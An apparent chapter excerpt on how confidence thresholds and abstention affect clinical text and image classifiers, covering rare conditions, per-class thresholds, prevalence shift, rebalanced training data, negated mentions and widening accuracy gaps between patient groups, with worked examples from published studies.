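Many diagnoses are rare. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested abstention on 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model, MedFuse, combines chest X-rays with measurements from the patient's record. Like many systems that assign diagnosis codes, it scores each condition separately, though it doesn't read notes.

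The system withholds its answer when the score is close to 0.5 and gives one when the score is near 0 or 1. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. They calculated it for all patients, then calculated it at each threshold for only the patients whose answers the system gave, and averaged those results over the whole range of thresholds.

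| Condition | Share of patients | AUROC without abstention | Average AUROC with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 0.718 | 0.755 |
| Respiratory failure | 28.4% | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| Shock | 18.0% | 0.820 | 0.748 |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 |

Abstention raised AUROC for all nine conditions that affected more than 23% of patients. It lowered AUROC for 15 of the 16 rarer conditions and hardly changed it for the other, conduction disorders of the heart. Strokes had one of the highest AUROCs without abstention, so poor initial performance can't fully explain the declines. Two other models that combine X-rays and records in different ways also did worse on average with abstention.

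Lechuga López and colleagues blame class-dependent miscalibration, meaning that the scores are much less reliable for patients who have a condition than for those who don't. MedFuse's expected calibration error averaged only 2.1 percentage points over all patients, but it was 49.2 points for patients with the condition and 8.9 for patients without it. The larger the error among patients with a condition, the worse abstention tended to work.

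However, that measure can give a large error even for a perfectly calibrated model. If 6% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a score of 0.06, the model is perfectly calibrated. But for the patients who have the condition, it predicts "no" with 94% confidence and is always wrong, so their calibration error is 94 points. Any rare condition that is hard to recognize will produce a large error this way, so the correlation, though real, doesn't prove that miscalibration caused the failure.

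Abstention can fail for a rare condition even with perfectly calibrated scores. Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients as follows:

| Score | Patients | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 45 |

Suppose a model scores 100 patients at 0.40 and 900 at 0.05, and each score matches the proportion of those patients who are ill. The AUROC is 0.70. If the system withholds its answer for the 100 patients scoring 0.40, because it is least certain about them, it removes the only patients the model had identified as more likely to be ill. The remaining 900 all have the same score, so AUROC drops to 0.50, no better than chance. Accuracy rises from 91.5% to 95%, because the system classifies all 900 as healthy and most of them are.

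This is probably part of what happened with the rarer conditions. The model seldom gives a patient with a rare disease a score near 1. It abstains first on the sick patients it partly recognizes, because their scores are middling, but still classifies those it doesn't recognize at all, giving them a confident but wrong "no".

Two attempts to improve the model fit this explanation. Temperature scaling slightly improved overall calibration but left the average AUROC with abstention at 0.705. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised it to 0.764, even though overall calibration error more than doubled. Heavier weights raise sick patients' scores, so the model probably gives more of them a confident "yes" instead of abstaining. The gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant, and the data came from only one hospital.

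If a doctor examines the withheld patients, leaving them out of the automatic results may do no harm. In the example, the doctor would see 40 of the 85 sick patients by reviewing only a tenth of all patients. The other 45 are the problem, since nobody would look at them. A report on a threshold should therefore give, for each condition, how many true cases the system labelled, how many it withheld and how many it rejected.

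### One shared threshold or one per class

Because a single threshold affects classes so differently, some developers set one for each class. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Magika* for a Google program that recognizes file types. They found that a score of 0.80 was reliable for HTML files (web pages) but not for PDFs. For each of 113 file types, they chose the threshold with the highest recall among those that gave 99% precision.

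Classes with equal precision can still differ in recall. On the test files, HTML had an F1 score of 94% and PDFs had an F1 score of 100%. If HTML's precision was still 99% on these files, its recall was about 89%.

Fratantonio and colleagues could set so many thresholds because they had about 10,000 validation files for almost every type. Medical datasets are rarely that large or that balanced. *MoBayes*, the clinical conversation system from the first section, kept one threshold for all diseases because its developers had only 50 cases for choosing it. One of its main tests covers 49 diseases, which works out to about one case per disease. With only one true case of a disease, almost any threshold below that patient's score looks perfect.

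Setting a separate threshold for each disease would take far more cases. The previous section required 99 error-free labels for a 97% target, so 49 diseases would need about 4,850. Even an 80% target takes 14 error-free labels per disease, or nearly 700 in total. If each disease has a 5% chance of passing by luck, two or three of the 49 could pass despite missing the target. Keeping the chance of any such mistake below 5% raises the requirement from 99 labels per disease to 227.

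Measuring the effect on a rare class requires a larger sample because most texts in a random sample belong to other classes. With the memory scorer at 0.55, a sample of about 200 texts would contain 99 labelled "specific". Finding 99 labelled "associate" would require about 2,000 texts, and finding 99 labelled "omission" would require over 3,000.

A shared threshold needs far less data because every label counts towards the same estimate. Fifty error-free labels would show that overall precision is at least about 94%. But they would give almost no information about any one disease, and a common disease could make up most of them.

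Separate thresholds also don't have to give every class the same precision. Raising the threshold for "associate" until its precision matched that of "specific" would make the system miss more associates, and it already finds only 66% of them. Someone who wants accurate counts might do better to lower that threshold.

If the scores are calibrated within each class and mistakes cost the same in every class, the cost rules give every class the same threshold. Average precision can still differ between classes, because some have more easy cases than others. If costs differ, the thresholds can be calculated from them. With a review cost of 0.2, for example, raising the cost of a false positive from 1 to 4 raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95. Neither case requires a sweep, but checking calibration within each class still requires labelled cases.

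With separate thresholds for each class, developers also have to decide what happens when the top label fails its threshold but another label passes. Suppose a note scores 0.60 for pneumonia, which needs 0.80, and 0.35 for bronchitis, which needs 0.30. Magika's rule picks the highest-scoring label among those that pass, so it would label the note "bronchitis" even though the model considers pneumonia more likely. For medical text, it is usually safer to abstain unless the top label passes.

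A hospital could set separate thresholds for common diagnoses and a shared one for the rest. For a diagnosis that appears only a few times a year, staff could check every case the system labels with it. That would take little time, and after a few years there might be enough checked cases to choose a separate threshold for that diagnosis.

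## Why over-prediction can survive a high threshold

At the highest threshold that Mistica and colleagues tried, their memory-scoring system still assigned one class slightly more often than it occurred. Whether a stricter threshold would remove such an excess depends on the prevalence of the class ($\pi$), the true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall), and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of documents outside the class that get the label.

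Out of $N$ documents, $\pi N$ belong to the class, and $\text{TPR} \times \pi N$ of those get the label. Another $\text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)N$ documents get it wrongly. Precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \dfrac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}}$$

A threshold can't change the prevalence. Raising the threshold lowers both the FPR and the TPR (recall), so precision rises only while the FPR falls by a larger proportion. In the 1,000-note example from the first section, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the FPR by three quarters, from 6.7% to 1.7%, and recall by less than a quarter. Raising it again to 0.95 cuts the remaining FPR by two thirds and the remaining recall by 43%, so precision gains less.

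The predicted-to-actual ratio depends on the same quantities:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \text{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \text{FPR}$$

Raising the threshold can't increase the number of true or false positives, so it never increases the total number of predicted labels. But the labels that remain may not be the right ones. Suppose the 60 false positives at 0.5 had the same distribution of scores as the 90 true positives. A threshold that removed a third of the labels would then leave 60 right and 40 wrong. The total of 100 would match the number of true cases, but precision would still be 60%.

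Raising the threshold can fix over-prediction when scores are inflated but still rank true cases above false positives. Over-prediction persists when false positives score as high as true cases, as can happen with some language models whose scores cluster near the maximum.

### A fall detector whose excess disappeared

Cheligeer, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *BERT-Based Neural Network for Inpatient Fall Detection From Electronic Medical Records*, give an example of over-prediction that a threshold did remove. Their model searched progress notes from three Calgary hospitals for patients who had fallen during their stay, about 3% of the total. The team set three thresholds for different uses. The published rates imply that the test set had 43 falls and about 1,250 patients without one, which gives these counts:

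| Purpose of the threshold | Falls found | False positives | Predicted-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 42 | 228 | 6.3 |
| Balance | 26 | 13 | 0.91 |
| High precision | 12 | 2 | 0.33 |

(For the middle row, the study gives a recall of 66.7% and a precision of 60.5%. It seems to have swapped the two, because no whole number of falls out of 43 comes to 66.7%, while 26 out of 43 is 60.5%.)

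Moving from the first threshold to the second removed 94% of the false positives but only 38% of the falls found. Most of the false positives must therefore have scored lower than most of the falls found. The high-recall version over-predicted because the team wanted it to miss almost nothing. The high-precision figures are less certain because they rest on only 14 labels.

### Scores inflated by rebalanced training data

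Developers often worry that a model will ignore a rare condition, so they train it on data in which the condition is more common. They may discard documents without the condition (undersampling), repeat documents with it (oversampling), or use SMOTE, which creates artificial cases by interpolating between real ones. If half the training documents have the condition, the model gives scores that suit a population where half the documents have it.

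The correction uses odds, meaning the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". If the prevalence was $\pi_t$ in training and is $\pi$ in use, then

$$\text{true odds} = \text{odds from the score} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

When half the training examples are positive but the real prevalence is 5%, the odds implied by a score must be multiplied by 1/19. A score of 0.9 implies odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. A score of 0.95 becomes a probability of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.95, chosen to be strict, would still accept some labels that are as likely to be wrong as right. A true probability of 0.9 requires a score of about 0.994.

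A higher threshold can fix the over-prediction. Because the correction keeps the scores in the same order, a threshold of 0.994 selects the same documents as correcting the scores and using 0.9. The usual sweep in steps of 0.05 would skip 0.994, though, so it might seem that no threshold works.

The inflation is well documented for models that use measurements rather than text. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh and colleagues, 2022) found that undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the rarer outcome. None of them improved ranking, and moving the threshold gave a similar balance of errors without the overestimation. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with several types of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing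 lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and worsened calibration. A review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), describes a similar result from 1,566 prediction models built on four health databases.

The evidence is less one-sided for text. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) trained BERT to find the roughly 9% of sentences that described a harmful drug effect, and tuned a separate threshold for each imbalance-handling method.

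| Training data for BERT | Precision | Recall | Predicted-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.9% | 70.7% | 0.90 |
| Undersampled | 69.4% | 75.2% | 1.08 |
| Oversampled | 79.3% | 76.8% | 0.97 |

Oversampling found more of the sentences at the same precision. However, the improvement was about as large as the variation between training runs, and AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.953. No method helped with an older, smaller type of network. Oversampling may be worth trying with a large model if the developers then choose the threshold on documents with the natural mix of classes.

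*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) explains that the odds correction is exact for random undersampling, which changes how common the cases are but not what they look like. SMOTE changes both, and in the paper's test the correction slightly raised the expected calibration error, from 0.090 to 0.096. Isotonic regression did repair the calibration.

Weighting one class more heavily in training can also cause over-prediction, sometimes intentionally. Hands and colleagues report figures for the Kentucky cancer registry's classifier that imply a predicted-to-actual ratio of 1.01 without weights, 1.16 with the 15-to-1 weights they chose, and 1.22 with 30-to-1 weights.

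### When the condition is rarer at a new site

Prevalence can also change after training. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the 1,000-note example has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 1.67%. With a prevalence of 10%, precision is 82%. If another hospital uses the same classifier and threshold, and only 2% of its notes describe the disease, the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 49 \times 0.0167/0.70} = 46\%$$

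The predicted-to-actual ratio rises from 0.85 to 1.52, so the system goes from assigning the label about 15% too rarely to assigning it about 50% too often. If the scores were calibrated at the first hospital, then by the odds correction a label at the second hospital needs a score of about 0.956 to be as reliable as one scored 0.8 at the first.

Published precision often comes from samples with an unusually high proportion of positive cases. *Facilitating Surveillance of Pulmonary Invasive Mold Diseases in Patients with Haematological Malignancies*, from 2014, describes a classifier that checks CT reports for signs of fungal lung infection. Of the study's 449 reports, 57% were positive, and precision was 84%. Assuming the same recall and false positive rate, the study estimated that precision would be 49% at a prevalence of 20%, 30% at 10% and 17% at 5%. At 5% prevalence, the classifier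 would flag more than five reports for every true positive.

These calculations assume that recall and the FPR stay the same, which they may not. The Kentucky classifier's FPR varied greatly with the type of report:

| Reports in the Kentucky test set | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a known cancer case | 78.9% | 97.9% |
| Categorized by staff but not linked to a case | 26.5% | 80.6% |

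Among the linked reports, the model flagged almost four out of five of those it should have rejected. Precision was still high because about 97% of the linked reports were reportable. If a clinic sent the registry many follow-up reports on known cancer patients, most of them with nothing new to record, the same model could over-predict badly.

The FPR also differed between the facilities that sent reports, and it wasn't clearly related to how many reports each one sent. Hands and colleagues suggest that laboratories may word their reports differently, or that some diagnose many unusual cases. Facilities also join and leave the registry over time. Correcting for prevalence can't account for these differences, because it assumes that documents within each class look the same as before.

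### Reference labels that record a condition too often

A classifier learns the habits of the people who labelled its training data. In Kentucky, staff had marked too many reports as reportable, so the ratio of 1.16 understates how much the model over-predicts. If the sample that reviewers reread is representative, the true ratio was about 1.45.

Raising the threshold is unlikely to remove over-prediction that comes from staff marking doubtful reports as reportable. Training on those labels raises the model's scores for doubtful reports, which can then score as high as clear cases. A threshold sweep won't reveal the problem either, because it treats those labels as correct.

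Diagnosis codes make imperfect training labels. Kennedy, Brodbelt and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting false-positive disease references in veterinary clinical notes without manual annotations*, warn that clinicians often code a diagnosis that later tests overturn. If nobody removes the old code, a model trained on it learns to predict a disease that was only suspected.

Language models now produce many reference labels, and they too can record diagnoses that the text does not state. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a language model to label whether pieces of generated text stated that a patient had a particular diagnosis. Measured against a human annotator's labels, the model missed no diagnoses, but 19 of its 51 positive labels were wrong. In 15 of those 19, it cited only symptoms as evidence.

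Only 3 of the 18 verdicts based on symptoms alone were right, so rejecting all 18 would have raised precision from 63% to 88% while losing 3 of the 32 correct verdicts. A reviewer also checked the evidence behind 186 positive reference labels and changed 118 of them to negative. A classifier trained on the unchecked labels would probably have learned to diagnose patients from their symptoms.

### Diseases that the text mentions but the patient does not have

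A note can name a disease for many reasons other than a diagnosis. The doctor may have ruled it out, suspected it, or recorded that the patient's father had it. Kennedy and colleagues cite a keyword search for a hormonal disease in the records of 210,824 dogs, in which only 12% of the matches were true cases. In a search for dislocated kneecaps, 42.7% of the matches were true cases.

Structured records have the same problem. *A rule-based electronic phenotyping algorithm for detecting clinically relevant cardiovascular disease cases* (2017) examined 66 false positives from a program that searched for heart disease and stroke. In 43 of them, doctors had suspected the condition and later dismissed it.

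More recent systems still make these errors:

- In *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (2025), a misspelling of "denies" led the program to record symptoms that the patient didn't have.
- In *A data and knowledge cross-level fusion-driven learning framework for detecting missing diagnosis* (2026), a doctor asked an eye specialist to check a diabetic patient for retinal disease, and the system recorded retinal disease.
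- *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that language models often code suspected conditions, which outpatient coding rules discourage. They also add codes for symptoms that another code already explains, such as difficulty walking in a patient with a displaced spinal disc.

These false positives can score highly because the text around them resembles the text around a true case. A note that rules out a heart attack may describe chest pain, an electrocardiogram and blood tests, just like a note that confirms one. The two notes may differ only by a single word or a sentence written two days later.

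In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) trained separate models to pick out findings that radiology reports describe as present, absent or uncertain, such as "possible edema". Uncertain findings were the hardest to learn, with an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.96 for absent ones. Only 309 training sentences contained an uncertain finding, which may be part of the reason. If no threshold meets the target for a type of finding, the system uses whichever comes closest. A user who doesn't know this might assume that every automatic label had met the target.

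### When "ER" means emergency room

Jiwani, Jeengar and Dhaka (2026), in *Noise Reduction in BERT NER Models for Clinical Entity Extraction*, measured how many false positives a threshold removes. Their models pick out words and phrases of a given type, such as drugs or biomarkers (molecules that help to classify a tumour), rather than labelling whole documents. In a sentence about breast cancer, the biomarker model correctly selected "ER", for estrogen receptor. It also selected "ER", with a score of 0.999, in a sentence about a patient with chest pain who was admitted to the emergency room. The model also wrongly selected "met", which was short for metastasis but is also the name of a gene.

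Jiwani and colleagues argue that simple thresholds are ineffective because softmax scores are often high even for wrong answers. They instead trained a decision tree to judge each selected word using the scores of the words around it. In the cancer sentence, "positive" and "breast carcinoma" also had small probabilities of belonging to a biomarker, while no other word did in the emergency-room sentence. They developed the method on their own records and then applied it without retraining to MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records.

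| Type | Threshold: true labels lost | Threshold: false positives removed | Decision tree: true labels lost | Decision tree: false positives removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 6% | 0% | 6% | 88% |
| Surgery | 1% | 32% | 2% | 55% |
| Drug names | 2% | 24% | 1% | 47% |
| Tumours | 0% | 41% | 2% | 87% |

The threshold made precision worse for biomarkers because it removed true labels and no false ones. For the other three types, it removed a quarter to two fifths of the false positives while removing few true ones. "Ineffective" is therefore too strong as a general description, although the decision tree removed more false positives in every row.

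On the team's own records, the threshold changed F1 scores by between −0.023 and +0.011, depending on the type, while the decision tree raised all six scores by between 0.003 and 0.037. The comparison may favour the tree because experts deliberately chose false examples that looked like true ones, and context matters most for those. Everyday errors might more often have low scores, which a threshold could catch.

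### What happens to counts and prevalence estimates

If a hospital counts labels to estimate how common a condition is, the share of documents that get the label is

$$\hat{p} = \text{TPR} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)$$

Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, used this formula to plan a clinical trial. Rearranging it gives an estimate of the true prevalence, known as the adjusted count, which *AuAu* (2026) uses to correct results from a language-model judge:

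$$\pi = \frac{\hat{p} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

The correction to a prevalence estimate can be large even when the classifier is very accurate. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* considers an observed schizophrenia prevalence of 1%. If recall is 99.5% and the false positive rate is 0.5%, the true prevalence is about 0.5%. In a study of UK police logs, *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. A correction based on human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

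For rare conditions, the adjusted count is only as accurate as the estimate of the FPR, a problem that *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) emphasizes for prevalences of 1 to 5%. At the second hospital in the example above, 3.03% of notes would get the label, and the formula would correctly return 2%. But the FPR of 1.67% came from 15 errors in 900 notes, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.9% to 2.7%. The formula would return a prevalence of 3.0% at the lower limit and 0.4% at the upper. Narrowing this range would require reading thousands more notes from patients without the disease.

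Combining several notes into one answer per patient adds false positives. Lee and colleagues looked for discussions about a patient's goals of care and gave each patient the highest score from any of their notes, of which there were about 18 per patient. At the strictest note-level threshold reported, the false positive rate was 1.9% per note. If errors were independent, about 29% of patients without such a discussion would still have at least one false positive. The real figure should be lower because errors probably cluster in the same patients. Even so, a threshold chosen on single notes is too lenient for whole records.

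The thresholds that Lee and colleagues report have predicted-to-actual ratios of 1.44, 0.95 and 0.83 at the patient level. The threshold with a ratio of 0.95 gives nearly the right total, but it would still weaken a trial because errors in both directions shrink the observed difference between two groups. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR), where TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would be 7.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 if people had read every record.

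### Waiting times from referral notes

A classifier can give badly wrong counts and still be useful for other statistics. Abdalla, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the target specialty of referral notes to estimate per-specialty wait times*, wanted to know how long patients in Ontario waited to see a specialist. Family doctors' referral notes often lacked a reliable record of the specialty, so the team trained a separate model to recognize each specialty. They took training labels from the billing records of patients with exactly one referral and one specialist visit in 2015.

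The acceptance rule required a precision of at least 70% and a recall of at least 30%. Models for nine specialties passed, and all nine gave far too few labels, with predicted-to-actual ratios between 0.40 and 0.60. The accepted model for general surgery had 72% precision and 31% recall, so counting its labels would give 43 referrals for every 100 true ones. The version with the best F1 score had 49% precision and 73% recall, which would give a count of 149.

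The waiting-time estimates were more reliable. The team ran the accepted models on 174,190 notes, and the median wait did not differ substantially from the median for patients whose specialty was known from billing. This is probably partly because a wait runs from the referral to the patient's first visit to that type of specialist, so a note wrongly labelled "cardiology" has no effect unless the patient later saw a cardiologist.

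Abdalla and colleagues also varied the threshold, and the estimated wait often levelled off at around 0.5, the value they had used. This suggests that a higher threshold would mostly have reduced the number of patients. The estimate could still be wrong, because the models missed about half or more of the referrals in every specialty. For example, if urgent referrals use clearer wording, the models would find more of them and the estimated wait would be too short. The team says that people would need to label notes by hand to check whether the ones the models found are representative.

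The precision figures may also be too high for the full set of notes. Orthopedic referrals often used special forms, and the team couldn't train a model for these referrals. The test data therefore can't show how often the other models misclassify an orthopedic referral as the type they were trained to detect.

### Finding the cause and choosing a repair

One way to test whether a higher threshold would help is to sort the labels a class receives into narrow score bands, such as 0.90–0.95, 0.95–0.99 and above 0.99, and have someone read about 50 documents from each band without seeing the scores or the existing codes. If the share of correct labels rises from 40% to 65% to 92% across the bands, the scores are inflated but higher-scoring labels are still more likely to be correct, so a threshold of 0.99 will work. If the share stays near 60% in every band, no threshold in that range will help.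 Fifty documents per band give a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell these two patterns apart but not to detect small differences.

The top band needs its own check even if it contains very few labels. *Predictive accuracy of a general-purpose artificial intelligence model for cut-out* (2026) tested ChatGPT's estimates of the risk that a screw would break through the bone after hip surgery. Only 18 of 989 patients scored 70% or more, and none of the 18 had the complication, so precision at that threshold was 0% even though the FPR was only 1.9%.

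The next step is to read the errors in the top band and note what they have in common. Hands and colleagues did this with 30 false positives and 30 misses. Different patterns call for different repairs:

| Pattern in the top band | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Precision rises with the score but is lower than the score | Rebalanced training data or a rarer condition | Correct for prevalence, or raise the threshold |
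| Reviewers reject labels that the reference data counts as correct | Over-recording in the training labels | Relabel, then retrain |
| The text names the disease but denies it, suspects it or refers to a relative | Mentions mistaken for diagnoses | Add features that capture context |
| Errors come from unfamiliar report types or wording | A change of site or source | Retrain on local documents |

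(Features that merely accompany a diagnosis can also mislead a model, often more for some groups of patients than for others.)

When a classifier moves to a new site, the number of labels it assigns doesn't reliably show whether precision has dropped. In the example with two hospitals, the share of notes that get the label falls from 8.5% to 3.0%, which looks reasonable for a rarer disease, while precision falls from 82% to 46%. Reading 50 of the labelled notes would reveal the drop. Measuring local prevalence and recall requires a larger random sample of all notes, and the hospital should repeat the check whenever a new clinic or laboratory starts sending documents.

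*Recovering Hidden Wildlife--Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) describes one way to estimate the new prevalence without labels, which is to adjust the estimate repeatedly until it best fits the scores of the new documents. According to earlier research it cites, this method is reliable only with few classes and a calibrated classifier. A hospital with hundreds of diagnosis codes would do better to read a sample of the new documents.

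Filtering mentions by context can work well, but it loses some true cases. *A Framework for Flexible Extraction of Clinical Event Contextual Properties* (Agarwal, Searle and colleagues, 2025) classifies each mention of a condition in records from a London hospital trust by whether the condition is present, belongs to the patient and is recent. Users typically keep only mentions that pass all three tests. The best BERT versions recognized 90% of present conditions, 95% of those belonging to the patient and 89% of recent ones. If the errors are independent, about 76% of the mentions that should pass all three tests would do so.

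A general language model may not make this step any easier. Llama 3.1 recognized only 3% of hypothetical mentions, even with nine examples in its prompt. Context classifiers may also need training examples of each disease. The best one that Kennedy and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.90 at recognizing mentions of a disease in animals never diagnosed with it, but only 0.73 for diseases it had not seen in training.

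If the scores carry little information, retraining can improve them. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), a model wrote a confidence score for each sentence it generated. Raising the minimum score from 8 to 10 removed almost three quarters of the sentences and left precision at 0.447. After the researchers trained the model to give more accurate scores, the same change raised precision from 0.560 to 0.642. But only 53 sentences had a score of 10, so coverage was very low.

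Retraining the whole classifier on local documents takes the most data. Kentucky had 1.38 million labelled reports, far more than most hospitals could collect. The local model had a predicted-to-actual ratio of 1.16 against the registry's own labels, compared with about 1.30 for the Seattle model. The remaining excess is partly due to the weights the team chose, and different weights could reduce it.

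## Groups for which abstention widens the accuracy gap

Raising the confidence threshold can make a classifier more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) first showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They attributed it to misleading features, which often accompany the correct label in the training data but don't determine it. A classifier that relies on such a feature can be confidently wrong about patients who don't fit the pattern, and a threshold leaves those errors in place because it removes only low-confidence predictions.

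### Five datasets with a misleading feature

Jones and colleagues tested abstention on three image datasets and two text datasets. They defined each group by the correct label and the misleading feature, then raised the threshold and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Find blond people in photographs | Gender | Fell |
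| Waterbirds | Tell water birds from land birds | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Find fluid around the lung on X-rays | Medical device in the image | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Find toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Decide how two sentences relate | Negation words | Rose from 65% to 75% |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. In the three mixed cases, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and it never rose by more than 10 points until very few examples remained. Even on MultiNLI the gap widened, because the worst group's accuracy rose by 10 points while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

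The X-ray task has the clearest clinical stakes. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung (pleural effusion) with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the drain. It will then be right about treated patients and healthy people without a drain, but it will tend to answer "no" for patients who have the fluid and no drain yet, who are the patients a doctor most needs to find. In a summary for the Stanford AI Lab, the team reports that abstention did not appreciably improve accuracy for these untreated patients.

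This is an image task, and the researchers made it harder than normal by selecting images so that the label matched the presence of a device in 90% of the training data. But clinical notes can contain the same kind of shortcut. A classifier might learn to recognize diabetes from the names of diabetes drugs, and then confidently label a newly diagnosed patient as not having diabetes because the notes don't mention those drugs yet.

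Everyone in the group "fluid but no drain" has the disease, so accuracy within it is recall among the patients for whom the system gives a prediction. If the model's confidence were low on its misses, a threshold would withhold many of them and recall would rise quickly.

### Why 50% accuracy is the dividing line

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues used the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For a yes-or-no task where the chosen answer has score $s$, the confidence is

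$$\kappa = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0, and a score of 0.8 gives 0.69. A right answer scored 0.8 therefore has a margin of 0.69, and a wrong one has a margin of −0.69. If $\tau$ is the threshold on this scale, the system keeps only margins of at least $\tau$ (right answers) or at most $-\tau$ (wrong ones). Its selective accuracy is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

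The main theorem covers symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution curves downwards to the left of the centre. The normal distribution is one example. For such a group, raising the threshold always increases accuracy if the model starts out right at least half the time, and always decreases it otherwise.

Abstention widens the accuracy gap for these groups because a threshold removes the middle of the distribution and keeps the two tails. The tail farther from the peak shrinks proportionally faster. That tail contains the wrong answers in a group with 80% accuracy and the right answers in a group with 40% accuracy.

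Suppose a yes-or-no classifier labels notes from 900 patients in group A and 100 in group B. The margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are set so that the model is right on 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

| Threshold on the score | Group A: right, wrong | Accuracy in A | Group B: right, wrong | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
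| None | 720, 180 | 80% | 40, 60 | 40% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 503, 56 | 90% | 17, 33 | 34% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 359, 24 | 94% | 9, 20 | 31% | 89% |

In group B, most of the labels that the classifier keeps at a threshold of 0.9 are wrong, although the threshold appears to work well judging by the last column alone.

A group can fall further behind even if its accuracy starts above 50%. If the model had been right on 60% of group B, its accuracy on that group would have risen to 66% and then 69%. The gap to group A would still have grown from 20 points to about 25, much as it did on MultiNLI.

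The 50% line is less reliable when a task has many labels. Doku's care-pathway model was well below 50% accuracy at first, but its accuracy rose steadily with the threshold. Most of its wrong answers had low scores, so its margins were not distributed symmetrically around a negative centre. When a classifier chooses among dozens of diagnoses, accuracy below 50% for a group is a reason to check how the threshold affects that group, but it doesn't prove that abstention will lower that group's accuracy.

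### What a threshold that ignored groups would do

A widening gap might seem unavoidable if one group is simply harder. Jones and colleagues tested this by comparing each classifier with an imaginary one, the group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference keeps the same total number of right and wrong answers as the real classifier, but it chooses them at random without regard to group. If the real classifier keeps a share $C$ of all its right answers and a share $I$ of all its wrong ones, a group that starts with accuracy $a$ would have an accuracy of

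$$\frac{aC}{aC + (1-a)I}$$

Whenever abstention improves average accuracy, $C$ is larger than $I$, so the reference improves every group that has both right and wrong answers.

In the example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps 520 of the 760 right answers (68%) and 89 of the 240 wrong ones (37%). If it kept the same shares in each group, group B would have about 27 right and 22 wrong answers left, for an accuracy of 55% instead of the actual 34%. Group A's accuracy would be 88% instead of 90%, so the gap would narrow from 40 points before abstention to 33.

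The real classifiers fell short of this reference for their worst groups because their errors there had unusually high confidence scores. An X-ray of an untreated patient shows no drain, and a model that relies on drains treats their absence as strong evidence of health. Errors in the worst groups scored too high with both the top softmax probability and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Dropout may not help much because every run uses a network that learned the same shortcut.

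### Training for equal accuracy first

The repair that worked best was to make the groups equally accurate before adding a threshold. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all documents, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data has a tenth of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

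Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for the average loss in group $g$. When group DRO gave the groups similar accuracy without abstention, abstaining below a confidence threshold raised accuracy at roughly the same rate in each group.

The method needs a group label for every training document, so someone has to know in advance which groups matter. A hospital usually records each patient's age and sex, but it won't have a list of the phrases its classifier wrongly relies on.

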